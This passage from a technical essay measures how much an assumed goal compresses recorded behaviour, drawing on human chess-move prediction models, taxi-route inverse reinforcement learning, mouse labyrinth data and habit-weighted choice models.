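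Even beginners' moves partly reflect the goal. *predicting chess and horses* (2019) reports how often novices played an engine's top choices in 6,082 positions where at least ten moves were within a quarter of a pawn of the best. They played the engine's first choice 17.8% of the time, its second 13.2%, its third 10.0%, and a move outside the top ten 24.5%. If each position had 32 legal moves, a random policy would need 5 bits per move. A code based on these frequencies would need about 4.2, of which 3.1 identify the move's rank or place it outside the top ten, and 1.1 pick a move within that outside group. The goal thus saves nearly 0.8 bits per move over chance, even though many moves in these positions are almost equally good. This saving is modest, and Lichess's hand-made rules save about as much over an unordered list on ordinary games.

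### Engines against imitation models

The comparison with chance does not show whether a goal predicts moves better than imitation does. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested this with nine sets of about 500,000 positions, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1999. They excluded the first ten half-moves of each game, which players have often memorized, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left.

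The paper compares Maia, a family of neural networks that learn to predict human moves, with two chess engines, Stockfish and Leela. Each Maia network was trained on 12 million games from one rating band. Stockfish was limited to searches 1 to 15 half-moves deep, and Leela learns from games against itself. Each accuracy below is the share of moves the model predicted correctly in its best rating band. The last column is an estimate, not from the paper. It assumes 32 legal moves and a code based only on the model's predicted move and how often that prediction is right, as with an epsilon-greedy planner.

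| Predictor | Best accuracy | Estimated bits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 15 half-moves deep | 41.1% | 3.9 |
| Strongest version of Leela | 46.0% | 3.7 |
| Maia trained on ratings from 1100 | 50.8% | 3.4 |
| Maia trained on ratings from 1900 | 52.9% | 3.3 |

The engines do far better than random guessing, which would be right about 3% of the time with 32 moves to choose from. But every Maia network predicted players' moves more accurately than every engine in all nine rating bands, and Maia was also better at predicting serious mistakes. The pattern is the same in Go. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that versions of the engine KataGo matched 35% to 43% of professionals' moves, while a network trained on professional games matched 57.8%.

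Weaker versions of Stockfish did not predict weaker players better. The deepest search was the best predictor even of players far below its level, and all versions predicted strong players better than weak ones. Limiting the search makes an engine lose more games, but it doesn't make its mistakes more human. A goal code for a weak player should therefore use a strong engine and allow for errors through beta or through sensitivity and consistency.

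Maia's advantage also depends on not counting its weights. A more recent network with 4.9 million weights would need about 157 million bits at 32 bits per weight. If it saves one bit per move over an engine, the savings equal the size of the weights after 157 million moves, or about two million games of 80 half-moves each. Lichess users played that many games in about two days. Imitation is therefore easily the shorter description for all of Lichess, but for a single game it is shorter only if sender and receiver already share the network.

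### Accuracy is not code length

Most research on predicting human moves reports accuracy, which is how often the model's most probable move was the one played. Code length depends on the probability the model assigned to the move played. Suppose two models both predict the right move half the time, and the player always chooses among the same five moves. The first model assigns 50% to its most probable move and 12.5% to each of the others, so its code length averages 2 bits per move. The second assigns 90% to its most probable move and 2.5% to each of the others. Its code length averages 2.7 bits per move, because each wrong prediction adds 5.3 bits.

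Jacob and colleagues report both accuracy and loss for the Maia network trained on players rated from 1900. It predicted 53.2% of moves, which would correspond to about 3.3 bits per move by the method used in the table. Its measured loss was 1.440, which is 2.08 bits if the paper uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The 1.2-bit difference comes from the probabilities Maia gives to moves other than its top prediction, which accuracy ignores. The estimates for the engines are probably too high for the same reason, so the gap in bits between the engines and Maia is uncertain. A proper measurement would fit a softmax planner to an engine's scores on the same games.

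*UniMaia* (2026) also reports expected accuracy, the average probability that a model gives to the human move. This is closer to code length but not the same. A model that gives two human moves probabilities of 79% and 1% has the same expected accuracy as one that gives both 40%, but encoding both moves takes 7.0 bits with the first model and 2.6 with the second. Expected accuracy sets a lower limit on code length, since an average probability of 40% means an average of at least 1.3 bits per move.

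Bits from these experiments are also not comparable with bits from the storage codes, because the experiments leave out memorised openings and rushed moves, which the storage codes have to handle. Still, a code of about 2 bits per move would be less than half the length of Lichess's. Lichess could not easily use it, because its encoder has to process thousands of games per second.

### Adding the goal to an imitation model

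An engine can predict human moves less well than Maia and still contain information that Maia lacks. An observer can test for this by combining the two and checking whether the code for the moves gets shorter than with Maia alone. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tried a simple combination, in which Maia explored ten continuations before choosing, and accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues used a similar search but controlled how far it could depart from imitation, and accuracy rose.

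Their method, Monte Carlo tree search, explores possible continuations one at a time. It prefers moves that have led to good positions so far and moves that Maia considers likely. Maia also estimates who is winning in each new position. At the end, the search has approximately found the policy π that maximises

Σ π(move) Q(move) − λ KL(τ ‖ π)

where Q is the estimated result of each move (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), τ is Maia's original prediction, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it. With a large λ, the result is Maia's own prediction. With λ near zero, it is the move with the highest estimated value. Setting the derivative to zero gives

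π(move) = λ τ(move)/(α − Q(move))

with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose Maia gives two moves probabilities of 60% and 40%, but the search finds that the second is better by 0.1, or 5 percentage points of expected score. With λ = 0.286, a value within the range they tested, the probabilities become 51% and 49%. The search then saves 0.29 bits if the player chose the second move and adds 0.23 bits if the player chose the first.

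If the KL divergence is reversed, as in the method Jacob and colleagues developed for the board game Diplomacy, the solution is τ(move) × exp(Q(move)/λ), rescaled to add up to 1. When τ is uniform, this is the soft-optimal policy. Adding a goal to imitation is therefore the same operation used in maximum entropy goal-directedness, except that it starts from a clone instead of the random policy.

The table converts the reported losses into bits per move, again assuming natural logarithms. The searches examined 50 positions per move. The last column shows the smallest λ tested, which gives the goal the most weight relative to imitation.

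| Players | Imitation alone | With the best λ | Saving | With the smallest λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rating 1500 | 2.13 | 2.11 | 0.016 | 2.31 |
| Chess, rating 1900 | 2.08 | 2.05 | 0.032 | 2.21 |
| Go professionals | 2.00 | 1.96 | 0.042 | 2.13 |

The savings are small but well above the standard errors, which are at most 0.005 bits. For players rated 1900, the search saves about 1.3 bits over 40 moves. Specifying the best of the five values of λ takes 2.3 bits, so the savings exceed this within two games. By the rough estimate above, an engine alone saves at least 1.1 bits per move over a random policy, so the imitation model already contains nearly all the information the goal provides about a move. The last column shows why the earlier attempt failed. Giving the goal too much weight makes the predictions worse than leaving it out.

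Two trends suggest that the remaining saving reflects planning: it grows with rating and tends to grow with thinking time. A planner should be more helpful for predicting the moves of players who can plan further ahead or have more time to do so. The accuracy gained from search also grows with rating, from 0.2 percentage points for players rated 1100 to 1.1 for those rated 1900. For players rated 1900, search added 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes each and 15 extra seconds per move, although the second figure has a standard error of almost 0.6.

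Search helped even more when a network had to predict players stronger than those it had trained on. Someone with records of only average players could therefore use the goal to guess how better players differ.

Besides adding a goal, the search uses the rules of chess to look at future positions, and it runs the network 50 times instead of once. Either difference could improve predictions by correcting the network's errors. Running the same search with values that reward something irrelevant, such as keeping knights on dark squares, would show how much of the compression gain depends on the goal of winning. Maia's estimates of who is winning were also learned from the same human games as its move predictions, so they don't give the search an independent source of information.

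Code length also doesn't show how much the goal matters to the players, because one careless move can lose a game that contains forty good moves but accounts for only a few bits of the code for the whole game. With the λ that best predicted 1900-rated players, the version with search scored 88% against Maia alone. Jacob and colleagues note that Maia alone plays hundreds of rating points below the people it imitates.

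### Does the saving survive better imitation?

The original Maia is no longer a strong imitation model, so the search may only have corrected its weaknesses. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares later models on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games. These include *Maia-2* (2024), which uses one network for all player ratings, and Allie, from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), which learns from whole games as sequences of moves. The paper's own model, Maia-3, treats each of the 64 squares as a unit and takes the current position and the last seven as input.

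| Model | Parameters | Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest rating band | 92 million | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 million | No | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | No | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | No | 57.1% |

Search adds only 0.2 percentage points to Allie's score, hardly more than the margin of error of 0.1 on each figure. It added between 0.2 and 1.1 points to Maia's. The comparison is loose because the players and search methods differ, but it fits the idea that better imitation leaves less for the goal to explain. The large Maia-3 scores higher without search than Allie does with it. The small Maia-3 has a loss of 1.387, or about 2.0 bits per move, but Monroe and colleagues give no overall loss for the large one.

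Part of the progress comes from information that has nothing to do with winning. The small Maia-3 drops from 55.4% to 54.0% if it sees only the current position, and the loss is greatest for weak players. Monroe and colleagues suggest that earlier moves reveal what kind of player is moving. *Otter* (2026) reports a larger effect, an extra 5.24 percentage points from the last 20 moves, and finds that the time left on the clock also helps. A perfect player needs only the current position and a few facts about castling and repetition, but people's choices depend on more than that, so any model that uses only the position is misspecified, with or without a goal. A fair comparison would give the goal code the same history and clock, which it could use to adjust beta during the game.

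Most of the remaining room for improvement is in predicting strong players' moves. Accuracy for weak and average players levels off at around 50%, which Monroe and colleagues attribute to inconsistent play that no model could predict. For very strong players, Maia-3 is up to 5 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier model without search, and larger networks improve accuracy several times as much as they do for weak players. Search also helped most with strong players, so larger imitation models may be learning from human games some of what search used to add.

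If so, a network that never receives a goal could still learn to plan towards one. Monroe and colleagues cite evidence of learned look-ahead in a network from the Leela project, though that network was trained to play well, not to imitate people. If Maia-3 has also learned to look ahead, adding search to it might save no bits, even though its predictions would depend on what helps a player win.

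## Recorded routes of drivers and animals

Recorded routes differ from chess, where the goal is known but perfect planning is out of reach. A computer can plan a route easily, but the observer has to work out where the driver or animal is heading and what it prefers on the way. Researchers usually fit each model to part of the data and score it on the rest. These held-out scores convert to bits per decision, but they leave out the bits needed for learning. Like the last block of a prequential code, they show which model predicts better after training, not which gives the shorter code for the whole record.

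### Taxi drivers at junctions

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses routes recorded from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over three months and more than 100,000 miles. The road network has over 300,000 segments and 900,000 possible moves between them. The reward model gives each segment a penalty that depends on its length, type, speed and number of lanes, plus an adjustable penalty specific to that segment. A route's probability is proportional to exp(−total penalty). The probability of a turn is the combined probability of all routes to the destination that start with that turn.

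The model learned from 80% of the trips and predicted 55,725 decisions in the rest. The goal-free baselines were two Markov models, which count what drivers did earlier at the same junction. One counts only drivers who arrived by the same last few road segments, as an n-gram model does. The other counts only drivers whose destination was in the same cell of a grid laid over the map.

The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithms, but its random baseline shows that they are natural logarithms. Random guesses were right 46.4% of the time. If every junction offers two or three choices, 22% of them must offer three. The average natural logarithm of the number of choices is then 0.781, which matches the reported score. The table gives the scores converted to bits.

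| Model | What it knows about the destination | Accuracy | Bits per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Nothing | 46.4% | 1.127 |
| Markov, last road segment | Nothing | 85.8% | 0.465 |
| Markov, last two segments | Nothing | 86.0% | 0.460 |
| Markov, 2-by-2 grid | Which quarter of the map | 85.1% | 0.460 |
| Markov, 100-by-100 grid | One of 10,000 cells | 73.1% | 0.600 |
| Markov, 2,000-by-2,000 grid | One of 4 million cells | 59.3% | 0.795 |
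| Reward model | Exact location | 91.0% | 0.346 |
| Reward model with time and traffic | Exact location | 93.2% | 0.290 |

Adding the destination to a Markov model barely improves its predictions. Including the destination's cell on the coarsest useful grid saves 0.004 bits per decision over using the last road segment alone. Finer grids make the predictions worse, because few earlier trips passed the same junction on the way to the same cell. The reward model saves 0.114 bits per decision over the best Markov model. It can use the exact destination because each road has the same reward on every trip, and the planner uses these rewards to predict the turn at each junction.

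Some of the 0.114 bits may come from the reward model's road features rather than from planning. These features let the model apply what it learns on one main road to another, and the Markov models have none. Ziebart and colleagues did not test a clone that received the road features and the direction of the destination. Such a clone might have closed much of the gap, as a direction feature did on open grids. The time and traffic reports save another 0.056 bits, but the comparison is fairer without them because the Markov models did not receive them.

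The held-out score also leaves out the model's size. Storing 300,000 segment costs at 32 bits each would take 9.6 million bits, while the reward model saves about 6,350 bits over the best Markov model across all the test decisions. The Markov models need large tables too, so a prequential code for all the trips would be a fairer test.

### Paying for the destination

These scores treat the destination as side information, so they exclude the bits needed to specify it. The paper's test of destination prediction uses 1,881 held-out trips. If the turn decisions come from the same trips, there are about 30 per trip, and the reward model saves 3.4 bits per trip over the best Markov model. Specifying one of 300,000 road segments as the destination takes 18.2 bits. With those bits included in the goal code, the reward model would still save about 5 bits per trip over random guessing, but it would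 use about 15 bits more than a Markov model that isn't given the destination.

Naming the exact segment uses more bits than necessary, since destinations on neighbouring streets predict nearly the same turns. A goal code could instead average over destinations, as Orseau and colleagues averaged over balloons, and use the route to narrow them down, though this happens slowly. The reward model's best estimate of the destination was off by 6.7 km on average after a tenth of the trip, and still by 3.3 km after nine-tenths. Taxi destinations are hard to predict because the drivers go almost anywhere. For a commuter with ten usual destinations, naming one takes 3.3 bits, about as many as the reward model saves on a trip.

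### Whole routes and the choice of planner

Predicting a whole route separates planning from learned preferences more clearly. Here every model received the start and the destination. The most probable route under the Markov model shared 62.4% of its distance with the driver's route. The fastest route, which needs no data about drivers' choices, shared 72.5%, and the reward model's route shared 82.6%. About half of the reward model's lead over the Markov model therefore comes from planning a fast route, and the rest from learned preferences, together with time and traffic.

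Those preferences matter because drivers often don't take the fastest route. Ziebart and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 recorded routes were the fastest according to commercial planning software. Shared distance, like accuracy in chess, can't be converted to bits, because it depends only on a model's most probable route.

The same team's *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) shows how much the planner matters when the features stay the same. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. At the first junction, a driver can take route 3 or a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. A planner that uses only the value of the best route after each turn gives route 3 a probability of 50% and the others 25% each. A planner that compares whole routes gives each a third, so encoding route 1 takes 1.58 bits instead of 2. On the taxi data, comparing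 whole routes raised the average log-probability of a trip from −7.91 to −6.85, a saving of 1.5 bits per trip if the logarithms are natural.

A goal can also score badly because of the method used to fit it. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied the 2008 algorithm to 19,359 taxi trips in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments. The algorithm's predicted routes overlapped with the drivers' routes about a tenth as much as the shortest paths did. An exact algorithm for the same kind of model did better than the shortest paths. The original work in Pittsburgh considered only a limited set of reasonably good routes, which may have hidden the problem.

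None of these later comparisons includes a Markov model, and Markov models are no longer the best goal-free baseline. *Modeling Trajectories with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) reports that recurrent networks, which keep a memory of the trip so far, predict real taxi routes much better than either Markov chains or inverse reinforcement learning. The reward model's lead in 2008 is therefore evidence only that it beats simple goal-free models like Markov chains.

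### Mice in a labyrinth

Animals add a difficulty, because their goals may change within a single recording. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) uses Rosenberg and colleagues' recordings of 20 mice moving freely through a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth has 127 nodes, and at each one a mouse can stay, go left, go right or turn back, where the walls allow. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could find water at one dead end. The other ten were not thirsty, and their maze had no water port.

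Their model builds the reward from a few goal maps, each of which assigns a value to every node. The weight of each map drifts over time:

reward at time t = Σ (weight of map k at time t) × (value of the node on map k)

For 500 time steps, a separate reward for every node at every step would need 63,500 numbers, while two maps with changing weights need 1,254. For the thirsty mice, the fitted maps have high values at the water port and on the way out to the home cage.

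The weights vary with the time step, so a model trained on some trajectories can use it to predict others. A fair goal-free baseline would need to use the time step too. Ashwood and colleagues compared their model with a random policy and with models whose reward stays fixed, none of which uses the time step. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) later found that a model that switches abruptly between a few rewards predicts the behavior of both groups of mice better than one whose reward drifts gradually.

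Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) added memory to the switching in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. Their model, SWIRL, has several hidden modes, each with its own reward. The chance of switching modes depends on where the animal is, and the reward and policy can depend on the last few places it visited. They found that the model predicts better with this memory than without it.

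Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, report held-out scores for several of these approaches on the thirsty mice. They divided the recordings into 238 sequences of 500 steps. The conversion to bits assumes that the paper's scores use natural logarithms, and the random-policy row is not from the paper.

| Model | Log-likelihood per step | Bits per step |
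|---|---|---|
| Random policy with four actions | −1.39 | 2.00 |
| One fixed reward | −0.87 | 1.26 |
| SWIRL, with a memory of two places | −0.73 | 1.05 |
| Three rewards and a recurrent network | −0.65 | 0.93 |

### An action table in disguise

In the second row, one fixed reward saves 0.74 bits per step over a random policy, but its gain over an action table is about zero. The reward has a separate value for every action at every node, so, by the theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, it is as flexible as the table. The table would score the same, apart from how it handles rare actions. Part of the 0.74 bits doesn't reflect a preference, because a mouse at a dead end can only stay or turn back.

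The models with several rewards have the same flexibility. In the model by Sheng and colleagues, each hidden mode amounts to its own action table, and the method then calculates a reward from that table. Ke and colleagues point out that SWIRL without memory similarly reduces to an autoregressive hidden Markov model, a standard goal-free description of animal movement, when each action fixes the next state. They describe that model as behavioural cloning without a reward. The rewards may help a biologist interpret the modes, but they are too flexible to shorten the code for the actions. The goal maps are more restricted, with one value per node instead of one per action.

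SWIRL saves 0.20 bits per step more than the single reward. It adds both switching and memory, so this difference doesn't show how much each contributes. Memory alone could account for a large part of it, because a memory of two places includes the mouse's direction of travel, which a node-by-node table doesn't record.

Suppose a corridor has 11 squares, with water at one end and home at the other. A mouse walks the full corridor 100 times, 50 times in each direction, and never turns back partway. On each of the nine squares between the ends, it goes each way equally often.

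| Code | What it has to learn or name | Code length |
|---|---|---|
| Action table, current square only | Frequencies for 9 squares | 927 bits |
| Action table, current and previous square | Frequencies for 18 combinations | 102 bits |
| Goal code that switches goals on arrival | Two goal squares and an error rate | 17 bits |

The goal saves 910 bits over the first table but only 85 over the second, which keeps track of direction. A goal-free model can therefore achieve nearly all of the apparent benefit of switching between water and home. The labyrinth comparison needs the same check, using an action table based on the current and previous node, without hidden modes or rewards.

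The last score in the labyrinth table may not be a code length. The recurrent network selects the active reward at each step, and its input, as the paper describes it, includes the action the mouse takes at that step. Suppose "left" has a probability of 90% under one reward, and "right" has a probability of 90% under another. A network that already has the action can always select the matching reward, so both actions get a probability of 90%. These probabilities add up to 180%, and a coin flip appears to take 0.15 bits instead of 1. A receiver could not decode such a message, because it would need the action to calculate the action's probability. If the test scores use this input, they overstate the compression.

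This could also help explain why the score improves as rewards are added, from 1.26 bits with one to 0.93 with three and 0.75 with six. With more rewards to choose from, the network can match each action more closely. The score for a single reward is unaffected, since the network has no choice to make.

### Goals read off the record

Recorded routes show that a reward can predict behaviour outside the laboratory. The reward model predicted nine out of ten of the taxi drivers' turns, even though the drivers met accidents, roadworks and passengers who changed their minds. It is harder to establish whether the reward is what the driver or animal wanted, because the researchers chose it after seeing the behaviour.

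For the taxis, the destination is where the vehicle stopped, so the observer learns the goal from the end of the same record that the goal is supposed to explain. The researchers also discarded about 30% of the trips because they were too short, too noisy or too cyclic. A destination is worst at explaining cyclic trips, such as those of a driver who circles while waiting for a fare. Removing them is sensible for a navigation system, but it raises the measured gain. The researchers made similar choices about road features, asking the drivers what influenced their routes before adding time and traffic to the model.

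For the mice, researchers named the rewards "water", "home" and "explore" after seeing where the high values lay, and they also chose the number of rewards. Sheng and colleagues settled on three because the task has two obvious events, drinking and returning home, and because earlier work used three, although four gave a better score. Even when Ashwood and colleagues simulated movements on a 5-by-5 grid from two known goal maps, models with two and three maps predicted held-out data equally well. The full code length would be shorter with two, because a third map adds 75 numbers to learn without improving the predictions.

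The difference between the two groups of mice is better evidence about what they wanted. The experimenters made one group thirsty, and the model of that group has a water map, while the model of the other group has an exploration map. A goal-free model could describe each group separately, but only the goal gives a reason to expect this difference before seeing the data.

### Habits that a reward misses

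In laboratory choice tasks, the experimenter sets the reward in advance, so a mismatch between reward and behaviour is easier to interpret. People in such tasks tend to repeat recent choices whether or not those choices paid off. One explanation is that a policy takes memory to store, and people trade reward against the amount of memory they use. The usual measure of that amount is policy complexity:

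policy complexity = average of log2 [π(action | state)/P(action)]

Here π is the person's policy and P is how often the person chooses each action overall. Someone who acts the same way in every state has a policy complexity of zero. For a given limit on complexity, the policy that earns the most reward is

π(action | state) ∝ P(action) × exp(beta × Q)

This is the soft-optimal policy multiplied by a habit term. It has the same form as the combination of imitation and search in chess, but it uses the person's own action frequencies instead of a model trained on other players.

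Suppose two buttons give equal rewards, and a person has been pressing the left one 80% of the time. A code based only on reward assigns each button a probability of one half, so every press takes 1 bit. With the habit term, the code assigns the left button 80%, and a press takes 0.72 bits on average. The right button's reward would have to exceed the left's by (ln 4)/beta for the model to assign both buttons the same probability.

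Two sets of data fit this formula well. In one, 91 people learned which response went with each of three or six pictures. In the other, 1,000 people played a game in which they had to switch between reporting where leaves were pointing and where they were moving. When the formula's weight on habit was allowed to vary, with 0 meaning no habit and 1 being the predicted value, it fell between 0.5 and 1.5 for 89% of the people in the first task and 96% in the second. For almost everyone, the model with the weight fixed at 1 was better than the adjustable one, after a penalty for the extra parameter. This comparison supports the predicted strength of habit, but it doesn't show how well habit alone would predict the choices, which is the baseline for measuring compression gain.

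Policy complexity is also the average number of bits per decision that a person's true policy saves over a code based on action frequencies. Not counting the bits for parameters, no goal code that predicts from the state alone can save more than this on average. If someone has a policy complexity of 0.2 bits, a goal can save at most 20 bits on average over action frequencies in 100 choices, even if the person earns the most reward possible with that much memory.
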